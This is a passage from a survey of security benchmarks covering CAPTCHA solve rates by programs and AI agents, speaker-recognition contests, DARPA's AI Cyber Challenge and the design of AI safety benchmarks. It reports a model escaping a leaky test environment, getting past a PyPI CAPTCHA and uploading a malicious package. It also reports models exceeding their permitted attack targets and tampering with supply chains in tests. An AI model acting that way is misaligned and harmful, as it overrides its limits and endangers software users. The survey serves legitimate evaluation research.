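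Independent product tests come closer to what a customer experiences. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives install the product as sold, expose it to current malware, and count both the malware it misses and the harmless software it blocks. The product can use its updates and all its layers of protection, so it can score well even if its static classifier is mediocre. Like Virus Bulletin's tests of spam filters, these tests are more useful to buyers than to researchers. Laboratories can also test only with malware they can obtain, which excludes attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

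There is little evidence about harm. Haque and colleagues cite more than 33 million blocked attacks on Android devices in 2024. This count leaves out attacks that succeeded, and it rises when criminals send more malware as well as when detectors improve.

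## CAPTCHA as both a benchmark and a defence

Websites show a CAPTCHA before opening an account or selling a ticket, on the assumption that people can solve it and programs can't. CAPTCHA researchers have often attacked puzzles that websites were using at the time, and computer vision researchers treated the same puzzles as test problems. The benchmark was therefore also the deployed defence, and every better solver harmed the sites that relied on it. In malware evasion contests, by contrast, contestants attack a copy of the detector that the organisers have set up for them.

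Each research group chose a CAPTCHA and reported how often its program solved it, rather than competing in a single contest. For a website that uses the CAPTCHA, the solve rate is the rate of missed attacks, and a person who fails the puzzle is a false alarm.

### The argument of 2003

In November 1999, the website Slashdot let its readers vote on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT beat Carnegie Mellon by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and every other school had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), who describe the poll in *CAPTCHA*, wanted a test that would let only people vote. Yahoo was already using one of their puzzles, a distorted word, to stop programs from opening free email accounts in bulk.

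They modelled their argument on cryptography. A cryptographer assumes that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, then proves that breaking the code would require doing so. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with a hard problem in AI. An early press account, *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, points out the advantage of the replacement, which is that most people can solve such problems easily. The argument needs five premises:

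1. A hard AI problem exists. An AI problem is a set of instances, each with a right answer $f(x)$. It is hard if no current program gets at least a share $\delta$ of the instances right within a time limit, and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write.
2. Most people pass the test. Only experiments can establish this, and some groups may do badly. Colour-blind people, for instance, may fail a test that depends on colours.
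3. Anyone with a program $B$ that passes the test often enough can use it to solve the AI problem. Formally, there is a program $A$ that calls on $B$, written $A^{B}$, such that
$$\Pr[B\text{ passes}]>\eta\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr_x\bigl[A^{B}(x)=f(x)\bigr]\ge\delta$$
4. The design is public. The attacker may know everything about the test except the random numbers behind each puzzle. A test that draws its questions from a secret book does not qualify, because an attacker who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.
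5. The AI problem is useful for something other than breaking puzzles.

If all five hold, the site can tell people from bots as long as programs fail, and once a program succeeds, somebody has solved a useful AI problem. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation". They more or less expected the puzzles to be solved by programs eventually, since most AI problems that researchers had stated precisely and publicised, such as chess, had been. That worried them less than it would worry a cryptographer, because an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, while a puzzle only has to resist programs for the minute in which a visitor answers it, and the site can then switch to another problem.

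A site can guard against programs that succeed some of the time by setting several puzzles in a row. A program that solves 1 puzzle in 10 will solve two in a row only 1 time in 100. As long as people do better than programs, enough repetition separates the two groups almost perfectly.

The argument does not account for who bears the loss when a program breaks a CAPTCHA: AI researchers get the new method, but Yahoo gets the fake accounts. It also leaves out bots whose owners pay people to solve the puzzles, because the proof covers only programs.

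### Twenty years of solve rates

A program first defeated CAPTCHAs the same year. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) reported solving 92% of the distorted words of the kind Yahoo used, and 33% of a harder version with several overlapping words. Designers made the text harder to read, and programs caught up again. *Video CAPTCHAs* cites solve rates of up to 60% for the puzzle that protected Microsoft's Hotmail.

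Google's engineers built a neural network to read house numbers in Street View photographs, which helped Google Maps to place addresses. They also tried it on the hardest text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own puzzle service for other websites. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2014) reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it solved 99.8% of these puzzles. The figure comes from a company that supplies bot detection, but Google had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. In December 2014 it introduced a box labelled "I'm not a robot", with a grid of photographs for visitors it was unsure about.

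Text puzzles stayed in use elsewhere, and in 2017 the company Vicarious published a new attack on them in *Science*. *A Generative Vision Model That Trains with High Data Efficiency and Breaks Text-Based CAPTCHAs* (George, Lehrach and colleagues, 2017) reports a program that solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA's text puzzles. That is well below Google's figure, but the program needed far fewer training examples. The paper counts a CAPTCHA scheme as broken once a program solves more than 1% of its puzzles, because a bot can keep trying.

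Photograph grids resisted automated solving for about as long as text CAPTCHAs had. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016), in *I Am Robot*, solved about 71% of them. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving 100%. Their program misclassified some photographs but always passed eventually, in about as many rounds as people needed.

### People and programs in 2023

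Premise 2 had also weakened by then. Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS “in the Wild”*, describe a study in which 1,400 paid participants solved 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use on popular websites. They set the results beside the best rates they could find for programs:

| Puzzle | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Programs, seconds | Programs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
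| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA photographs | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha photographs | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | | 5.3 | 96% |

By the hCaptcha figures, the site turns away 19% to 29% of people but only 2% of programs. Because people fail more often, the site would separate them from programs better by admitting the visitors who failed, at least until attackers noticed.

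The comparison is less direct than it looks in the table. The researchers measured people's performance but took the programs' rates from earlier papers, which tested other versions of the puzzles, some of them years before. For distorted text they did not know the right answers, so they checked whether at least two of three participants agreed. Their results also count people who gave up partway through. These limitations could not plausibly turn 98% for programs against 81% for people into a safe margin for the defender, though, and Searles and Tsudik concluded that puzzles of these types can no longer distinguish people from bots.

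The puzzles were a considerable burden on honest visitors. Half of the main study's 1,000 participants met the puzzles while creating an account, as they would on a real site, and took 26.7% longer on average to solve them than those who had agreed just to solve puzzles. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were paid. A shop could lose a larger share of its customers, since they aren't paid to continue.

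### A price instead of a barrier

Automated solve rates did not determine abuse, because attackers could always pay people to solve the puzzles. Text puzzles were therefore unsafe even before the first good solver, and they still had some value after 2014. Searles and Tsudik describe "CAPTCHA farms", where people solve puzzles in real time for very low pay. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found services selling solutions for about $1 per 1,000. *COGNITION* (2025) cites services that were still operating that year, including one that combined human workers with software.

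A puzzle therefore adds a cost to each fake account instead of preventing it. If one attempt by a program costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a human solver charges $h$, the attacker pays about

$$\min\left(h,\ \frac{c}{p}\right)$$

per puzzle. At $h$ = 0.1 cents, the puzzle deters someone who wants a million accounts worth a twentieth of a cent each, and does nothing about a ticket tout who makes $50 on a seat. A better program matters to the attacker only once $c/p$ falls below the human price. A program with a solve rate of 20% can cross that line while one with 95% does not, if the second is expensive to run.

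It is hard to say how much harm CAPTCHAs prevented. Nobody can observe the accounts that attackers found too expensive to create, and much of the published evidence on bot damage comes from interested parties. Even Searles and Tsudik, who are critical of CAPTCHAs, cite a 2021 Forrester Consulting report on online fraud distributed by Google, which sells bot detection.

### Scoring the visitor

CAPTCHA services responded by relying less on the answer to the puzzle. Google's tick-box system assesses the visitor's behaviour and browser data, and shows photographs only if the result looks doubtful. In 2018 Google added a version with no puzzle, which gives the website a score between 0 and 1 for each visitor and lets the website choose the threshold. Website owners then have the same difficulty choosing a threshold as a bank using voice scores, and most have no visitor data labelled as human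 or bot to help them set it.

The user study includes a rare outside measurement of such a system. At reCAPTCHA's easy setting, 85% of participants passed with the tick box alone, compared with 71% at the hard setting. The service therefore did not pass 15% to 29% of real people on the tick box alone, though most of them could still pass by solving the photographs. The participants were paid workers solving one puzzle after another, which may have looked suspicious. Searles and Tsudik cite an earlier paper in which programs passed the tick box 100% of the time.

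The 2003 argument does not apply to behavioural scoring. Companies keep their scoring rules secret, but von Ahn and colleagues had ruled out secrets because a leak would let attackers through without any progress in AI. An attacker who gets a good score has also not solved a useful AI problem, so AI research gains nothing when the defence fails. Searles and Tsudik consider CAPTCHA a misnomer for these systems, partly because the P stands for "public".

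### AI agents in full web pages

Most older solvers performed a single task, such as reading a word in a picture. From 2025, researchers tested AI agents, which are general models that operate a browser through screenshots, clicks and key presses. An agent has to find the puzzle on the page, work out what to do, do it and submit the result. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), Luo, Li and colleagues tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, while people solved 93.3%.

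That lead disappeared within a year on many of the same puzzles. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that leading models solved 80% to 100% of several older logic puzzles. They then designed 27 new types, on which people scored 98.8% and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 5.9%. The contrast is partly due to selection, because they kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash had solved less than 30% of a trial set. The result shows that people can still find puzzles that current models fail if they look for them, but it doesn't indicate how the next models will do.

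Liu and colleagues also argue that the cost of running models protects sites. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort cost $3,122 to run, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. But an attacker would choose Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 3.2% of the puzzles for $6.50 in total, or about 40 cents per solved puzzle. Paid human solvers would be far cheaper than either model. They need about half a minute per puzzle and almost never fail, so the new puzzles protect a site from models but not from the older threat of paid solvers.

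Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, separated recognising the answer from acting on it. They gave eight models ten types of puzzle on clean web pages and again on pages with distracting content. For eight of the types they also ran a version that accepts a right answer only if the agent's recorded actions fit the way a person would have reached it. These are the solve rates for the four strongest models:

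| Model | Clean pages | Cluttered pages | Eight types, answer only | Eight types, actions checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 11.3% |

Four of the eight models read distorted text perfectly, so the 2003 puzzle is no longer a useful test. When the models' actions were checked as well as their answers, every strong model's success rate fell and the ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.6, which led clearly on answers alone, dropped to third. The researchers wrote their own rules for these checks, which are much simpler than a commercial service's, so the rates do not predict success on live sites.

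An incident that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 fits this pattern. The company was testing the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos 5 in an environment that should have been closed, but the evaluators had left it connected to the internet. The model tried to register at PyPI, the public index of Python software, to upload a malicious package. According to *Anthropic Finds That Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHA* (Sizov, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript deal with the CAPTCHA on the sign-up form. At one point the model read the letters in a picture immediately, but the registration still failed. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of another attempt, in which the model went back and forth over which shape was the odd one out until the puzzle expired. Getting past the sign-up form took the model a great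 deal of effort, but it did eventually upload the package.

Small models can fail at an even more basic step, pressing the submit button. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with 9 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. The model solved 56.6% of puzzles that were submitted automatically after the last move, but at most 0.5% of any type that required it to press a button. Three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2% of the whole set, and people solved 94.1%. After training on such puzzles, the small model reached 71.7%. A solver of that size is cheap to run, which matters more for abuse than a few points of accuracy.

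### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The gap between answering a puzzle and acting on the answer has narrowed quickly. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) again tested agents' actions, this time on nine types of puzzle. With the same existing agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.9% and Opus 4.8 passed 61.1%. GPT-5.5 reached 80.0% with the group's own software.

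GPT-5.5 passed 60 of the 90 tasks. On another 13, it gave right answers that the checks rejected, so the checks rejected 18% of its 73 right answers. In the June results, they rejected roughly 73% of Claude Opus 4.6's right answers. The share clearly fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the software and the puzzles differ somewhat between the two studies.

The October study does not include the models of autumn 2026, but *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them on 125 new puzzles that require a sense of three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa round a corner. It describes the older CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved. On the new puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. Three of the researchers, who had not helped to build the puzzles, solved 94.1%. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2%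 on one of the three test sets.

The kind of failure has changed too. Ding and colleagues traced 57.1% of 380 failures by the three leading models to misreading the screen. None came from clicking in the wrong place, a common fault in mid-ranking models in June. So the best models can now operate the page, and their remaining weakness on these puzzles is mostly visual. However, *TuringSpace* does not check whether the actions look human, and how the autumn models would do against behavioural scoring is still unknown.

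Even with a lead of 20 points, a site would have to repeat the puzzle many times to separate people from bots reliably. Suppose it wants to reject no more than 5% of people and admit no more than 5% of bots that use GPT-6 Astra. If each puzzle is an independent draw at the published rates, the site has to set 33 puzzles and allow four mistakes. People took 33 seconds per puzzle, so an honest visitor would need about 18 minutes. The 2003 theorem still holds, but von Ahn and colleagues wrote that puzzles which take people a long time are probably useless in practice.

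### Which advances came from breaking puzzles

Most of the AI advances that broke CAPTCHAs had already been made for other purposes, rather than by attackers working on the puzzles, as originally promised. Mori and Malik used techniques from general object recognition. Google built its recogniser to read house numbers for its maps. The program that beat the photograph grids in 2024 was adapted from an existing object recogniser, and the models that solved the logic puzzles of 2025 are general-purpose systems that companies built to write code, answer questions and operate software.

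Among the older results, the 2017 paper in *Science* best supports the promise. It used text puzzles as its main demonstration and reported that its model matched or beat neural networks at reading text in photographs with a small fraction of the training data. But Google had given up on text puzzles three years earlier, and most of the field continued with conventional neural networks.

CAPTCHAs helped AI through the answers of people who passed them, a benefit that did not depend on any program breaking the test. Von Ahn's later project reCAPTCHA, which Google bought in 2009, showed people words from scanned books that text-recognition programs had failed to read. The answers helped to digitise the books, and Google later used puzzles to label images for machine learning.

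Evidence from the standard puzzles also counts against the usefulness premise. Ding and colleagues tested two agents that other groups had trained to solve common CAPTCHAs, and the agents solved 3.5% and 1.6% of spatial CAPTCHAs. Skill at the common puzzles evidently carried over to very little else, although both agents are much smaller than the leading models.

The new puzzles did better and came close to what von Ahn and colleagues hoped for, a precisely stated puzzle whose solution turns out to be useful. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 solved examples generated by the same programs as their test, and its solve rate on the test rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. The model also improved by 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms, and by between 7 and 20 points on three tests of where a robot should point or act, although its training included no robot data. The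 researchers wrote these puzzles to test and train AI, so the model could learn from them without any website losing its protection.

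## How contests steer researchers and how winning methods reach products

Researchers enter a shared task for a rank, a publication and a score that anyone can compare with last year's. They get much less credit for work that doesn't improve the score. Some researchers spent years preparing the data for ASVspoof 5, but that work could not win them the contest. The main ranking in the 2005 spam track did not count speed, even for a filter that needed weeks to sort one mailbox. In DARPA's 1999 intrusion tests, the teams explained their errors only after the scoring, so a good explanation earned no points. Researchers probably get the least credit for maintaining a system, since organisers rarely score the same system again a year later.

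### Many systems for one answer

A team can often gain a few places by combining systems, which speech researchers call fusion. Each system scores a trial, engineers calibrate the scores, and the team submits a weighted sum:

$$s=w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the calibrated score from system $i$, and the engineers fit the weights $w$ on development data. When systems make different mistakes, their errors partly cancel, so the sum is usually more accurate than any single score.

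I4U, a consortium of universities and companies, entered five NIST speaker evaluations this way. Lee, Hautamäki and colleagues (2019), in *I4U Submission to NIST SRE 2018*, compare its entries with the best single system in each. These are the equal error rates (EERs):

| Evaluation | Systems combined | Combined entry | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7 | 5.90% | 6.10% |
| 2010 | 13 | 2.23% | 3.55% |
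| 2012 | 17 | 2.30% | 3.70% |
| 2016 | 32 | 8.59% | 11.48% |
| 2018, telephone | 7 of 12 | 5.11% | 5.86% |
| 2018, video sound | 11 of 12 | 10.18% | 12.06% |

In 2016, fusing 32 recognisers cut the error by a quarter. A bank that wanted the same improvement would have to maintain all 32 and run them on every call. Lee and colleagues concede that such a large combination may be hard to deploy, but defend it as a way for many laboratories to reach a goal that no single system could.

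From 2016 to 2018, the error rate of the consortium's best single system on telephone speech fell from 11.5% to 5.9%, largely because of x-vectors. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different languages, but a bank would probably have gained more by replacing its recogniser with a newer one than by running 32 of them.

### Whether benchmarks narrow a field

When one score determines both rank and publication, researchers have a reason to stay with methods that already score well. Koch and Peterson (2024) centre their sociological critique on this incentive and call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a term that *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) adopts.

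Several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's argument that this was partly due to benchmarks that reward one or a few values, such as accuracy. These benchmarks favour deep learning models, which reliably score better with more data and computing power. Koch counts privacy violations, harm to underpaid data workers and high energy use among the consequences.

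Funders can also steer a field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with the authority and money to make common tasks the norm in AI research, which helped move the field from symbolic AI, based on explicit rules and logic, towards machine learning.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of power and injustice in AI evaluation, cites Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), whose title compares benchmarking to athletic competition. The comparison suits the Deepfake Detection Challenge, where the leading team was removed after a dispute over the rules on outside data, and another team won. A company buying a detector needs to know how often it will fail more than which team won.

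The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, however, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that benchmarks brought deep learning into the mainstream. He recalls that many researchers looked down on it until striking results on ImageNet, a test they all understood, began to change their minds.

The security contests give some support to both sides. In the 2005 spam track, a filter based on data compression, an unusual method, came first on the public mail. By ASVspoof 5, the top entries had much the same core design. A common test seems to help an unfamiliar method that already scores better, but to do little for one that would first need years of work. It is harder to show that the narrowing did damage, since older methods may have faded because the new ones were better, as i-vectors did once x-vectors beat them on most speaker tests.

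### The case for competitions

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argue for more contests in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). Their main concern is leakage, which lets a model use information it should not have, such as test answers in its training data. They found detailed information about Kaggle's standard test datasets in every major language model they tried. They would treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network to a model.

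No published, fixed benchmark can meet that standard. Sculley and colleagues therefore accept that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a result exactly, and recommend a steady supply of new tasks that many teams attempt at the same time. Competition organisers already have ways to run them:

- They can run the entries on an isolated computer with no network access.
- They can ask for answers that nobody knows yet. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published findings.
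- They can collect the test data after the deadline. The Konwinski Prize freezes the entries for three months, then tests them on software problems that people reported on GitHub in the meantime.

Even careful organisers can accidentally leave clues to the answers in their data. For a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings and matched the averages and spread. But they had computed the artificial signals with 16-bit numbers and the background with 32-bit numbers, and the tiny difference was enough to identify the positive examples. The packet counters in DARPA's air base simulation were a similar shortcut.

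The argument is strong on leakage but weaker on whether contest results hold up elsewhere. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran on Kaggle, kept its final test clips secret, but the results on half of them were still misleading. Sculley and colleagues give one example of results that did hold up. In a contest on predicting how fast mRNA degrades, teams improved on the best predictions by 25% in four weeks, and the hosts confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer molecules. But Sculley and colleagues list the general link between contests and real-world performance as a subject for future study. Without that evidence, the term "gold standard" applies more to the cleanness of contest measurements than to their value in predicting real-world performance.

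All ten of Sculley's co-authors work at Kaggle, which Google owns and which would benefit from the advice. Sculley entered the TREC Spam Track in 2007, co-wrote *Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), and later ran Kaggle, where he did the work for the position paper. The paper cites the book to explain that models are hard to move from research into production because real data often differ from the training data.

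### A speaker contest without the sound

NIST designed its 2014 i-vector challenge to attract machine learning researchers who had never worked with speech. Teams didn't have to process audio, because NIST gave them i-vectors already computed from telephone calls in its 2004 to 2012 evaluations. They received five vectors for each of 1,306 known speakers and compared them with 9,634 test vectors, for a total of more than 12 million trials. NIST released the speaker labels for the development data only after the contest.

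Speech Technology's *NIST Speaker Recognition Challenge Shows Improvement* reports more than twice as many participants and nearly twice as many systems as before, apparently meaning the 2012 evaluation. Raytheon, IBM and 3M took part. About 75% of participants beat NIST's baseline, and the leading system improved on it by about 38%. These figures suggest that newcomers could do useful work quickly, but they don't show how many entrants were new to speech. A lead over the baseline also doesn't measure progress over the best systems of 2012.

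The format was used at least once more, in a contest that gave teams 15,000 labelled vectors in 50 languages, as *KU-ISPL Language Recognition System for NIST 2015 i-Vector Machine Learning Challenge* (2016) describes. I-vectors were still dominant in 2016, which *The Intelligent Voice 2016 Speaker Recognition System* (2016) attributes to their accuracy, low computing requirements and fit with machine learning techniques.

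By 2018, i-vector systems were far behind x-vector systems. In that year's I4U entry, the best i-vector system had an equal error rate of 12.4% on telephone speech, and the best x-vector system had 5.9%. The improvement came from a better way of turning sound into numbers. NIST had fixed that step for everyone in 2014, which simplified the task and attracted participants but also kept them from working on the step where the next advance was possible.

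### A contest planned for deployment

DARPA designed its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) to produce tools that people would use. It ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Teams built what DARPA calls cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025.

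Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' data. Several of the researchers had competed in the final, and others had organised it. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects such as curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training. The teams' systems then ran on their own for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

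The points reflected how much of a developer's time a submission would save or waste:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that repairs it | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the submissions for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For everything except bundles, a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Inaccurate teams also lost part of their total on each project. The loss was 6% for a team with half its submissions right and 13% for one with 40% right. Both figures fit the multiplier

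$$m=1-(1-r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of accurate submissions. The penalty is mild for a team that occasionally guesses, and grows quickly for one that floods developers with bad reports.

The rules still allowed wasted effort. They penalized a duplicate trigger only for being late, so every team submitted triggers as fast as it could. After a crash, one system produced more than 1,200 triggers for a single flaw and little else.

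DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues before reporting any to the projects. Some did not count as security flaws. A contest can score a crash automatically, but whether it counts as a security flaw depends on the project's rules. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a document, so it does not treat a flaw that only causes such an error as a security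 problem.

DARPA's cost figure of about $152 per task also needs careful interpretation. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful trigger, patch, verdict or bundle as a task and gives total spending of $359,000. That implies about 2,400 successes, so the same flaws must have been counted many times. Dividing the spending by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 each. This overstates what a single buyer would spend, because seven teams worked on the same flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of two years of development.

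The final ranking reflected how reliably the systems ran more than how good their methods were. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the security company Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues later found that ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They estimate that a system applying such simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to research methods, but a company buying such a system would also care whether it keeps running.

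### What became of the seven systems

According to DARPA (2024), teams could accept prizes only if they agreed to release their systems. All seven finalists did. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) reports that the agencies set aside another $1.4 million for teams that put the technology into critical infrastructure software, awarded in increments of $10,000 up to $200,000 per finalist.

More than half a year after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven openly released systems were largely unusable outside their original teams. Each depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Every team had also built its own software for tasks such as tracking spending, and nobody could use the best component of one system in another. Some teams did more than the rules required, and Trail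 of Bits released a version that runs on a laptop.

Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, built an open toolkit called OSS-CRS to solve these problems. It runs different systems through one interface, on an ordinary machine, with a spending limit for each. They moved the winning system to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. By April 2026, the count had risen to 25 bugs in 16 projects (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has accepted OSS-CRS as an early-stage project.

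Another finalist, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest. Woeste reports that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. This is good evidence that the methods work on software that contest organisers did not prepare. But the main users of these methods are still the teams that built them.

Infrastructure operators have been slower to adopt them. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that DARPA's introductions had "varying degrees of success" and that many organisations were not eager to adopt new technology.

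Maintainers already receive more reports from AI tools than they can check. The curl project stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Patches help only if they are correct, and in the final, 16% to 21% of the patches from the two top teams were wrong. Diecks describes a later review of 630 AI-generated patches in which 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, one faulty patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave edges the wrong colours.

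OSS-CRS reduces such errors by collecting patches from several systems and choosing the one most likely to be correct. This is fusion again, but it is more economical here because a software project has to repair each flaw only once, whereas a bank would have to run every recogniser on every call.

### Data, people and buyers

Contest methods can also spread without a toolkit, for example through shared data. *Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019) used 17,424 vectors from 3,769 speakers in NIST's 2014 i-vector challenge to study how to express the strength of voice evidence. The contest data had thus reached forensic research five years later, though that is still some way from a tool in a police laboratory.

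People also take methods with them when they change jobs. In the analysis of the AIxCC final, three members of Team Atlanta list Microsoft as an employer, including the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, who also remains at Georgia Tech. According to a footnote, two of the three did the work mainly at Georgia Tech. Microsoft now works on the same problem. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. The shared employer makes some transfer of knowledge likely but does not prove that the pilot uses the contest's methods.

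Buyers can get a method into products by requiring a test result. Vendors use contests for publicity. SpeechPro promoted its VoiceKey product as a participant in the i-vector challenge, and Speech Technology magazine published the claim without giving a score for the product. The US government, by contrast, requires biometric systems that check identity for its own services to meet the false match rate in NIST's guidelines, regardless of their rank in a contest.

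## What the record implies for the design of AI safety benchmarks

Developers test large language models for safety before release, and government institutes now test some of them too. Safety benchmarks work much like security contests and share many of their weaknesses. Researchers have begun to measure how much some of these weaknesses matter.

### Three kinds of benchmark

Refusal benchmarks send a model harmful requests, such as asking for help with fraud, and count how often it complies. The better ones also include harmless requests that sound suspicious, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Complying with a harmful request corresponds to a missed attack, and refusing a harmless one corresponds to a false alarm.

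Dangerous-capability benchmarks measure whether a model could cause or assist serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's network. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who had bypassed them.

Conduct benchmarks give the model a simulated job, with email, files and software tools, and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't. Researchers call this planted opportunity a honeypot.

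| Kind | What testers count | What they take the score to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests fulfilled, harmless requests refused | How the product will treat requests from the public |
| Dangerous capability | Difficult tasks completed | How much the model could help an attacker |
| Conduct | Simulated jobs in which the model oversteps | How the model will behave in real work with little supervision |

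### The claim behind the score

NIST's speaker evaluations measured how often systems confused ordinary speakers, and problems began when people treated that error rate as a measure of security. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users believe it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to assess the construct validity of language model benchmarks. It warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading, and it offers designers a checklist.

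*Safetywashing* (2024) compared results across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training compute. A company could therefore do no safety work, train a larger model and announce it as safer, which is the practice the title refers to.

Those benchmarks can still be useful despite the correlation, because a more capable model may be safer in some ways, for instance by understanding instructions better. But they can't show whether safety research achieved anything, since the scores would probably have risen anyway. *Safetywashing* proposed defining AI safety research as work on goals that are separable from general progress in capability. That definition is sensible for judging research but less helpful to customers, who want a safe model whatever the reason for its safety.

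*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extends the question to 56 AI benchmarks, using two ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that tests of the same property agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different properties give different results. The 2024 study in effect checked discriminant validity.

Some recent alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, do better on that check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed OpenAI's safety report on its newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's most capable release for cybersecurity, but it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, so those scores at least did not simply rise with capability. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder with each model, so he takes level scores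 to mean that OpenAI is falling behind. He may be right, but level scores alone are not enough to tell.

Convergent validity, the agreement between tests of the same trait, looks worse. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often in those simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

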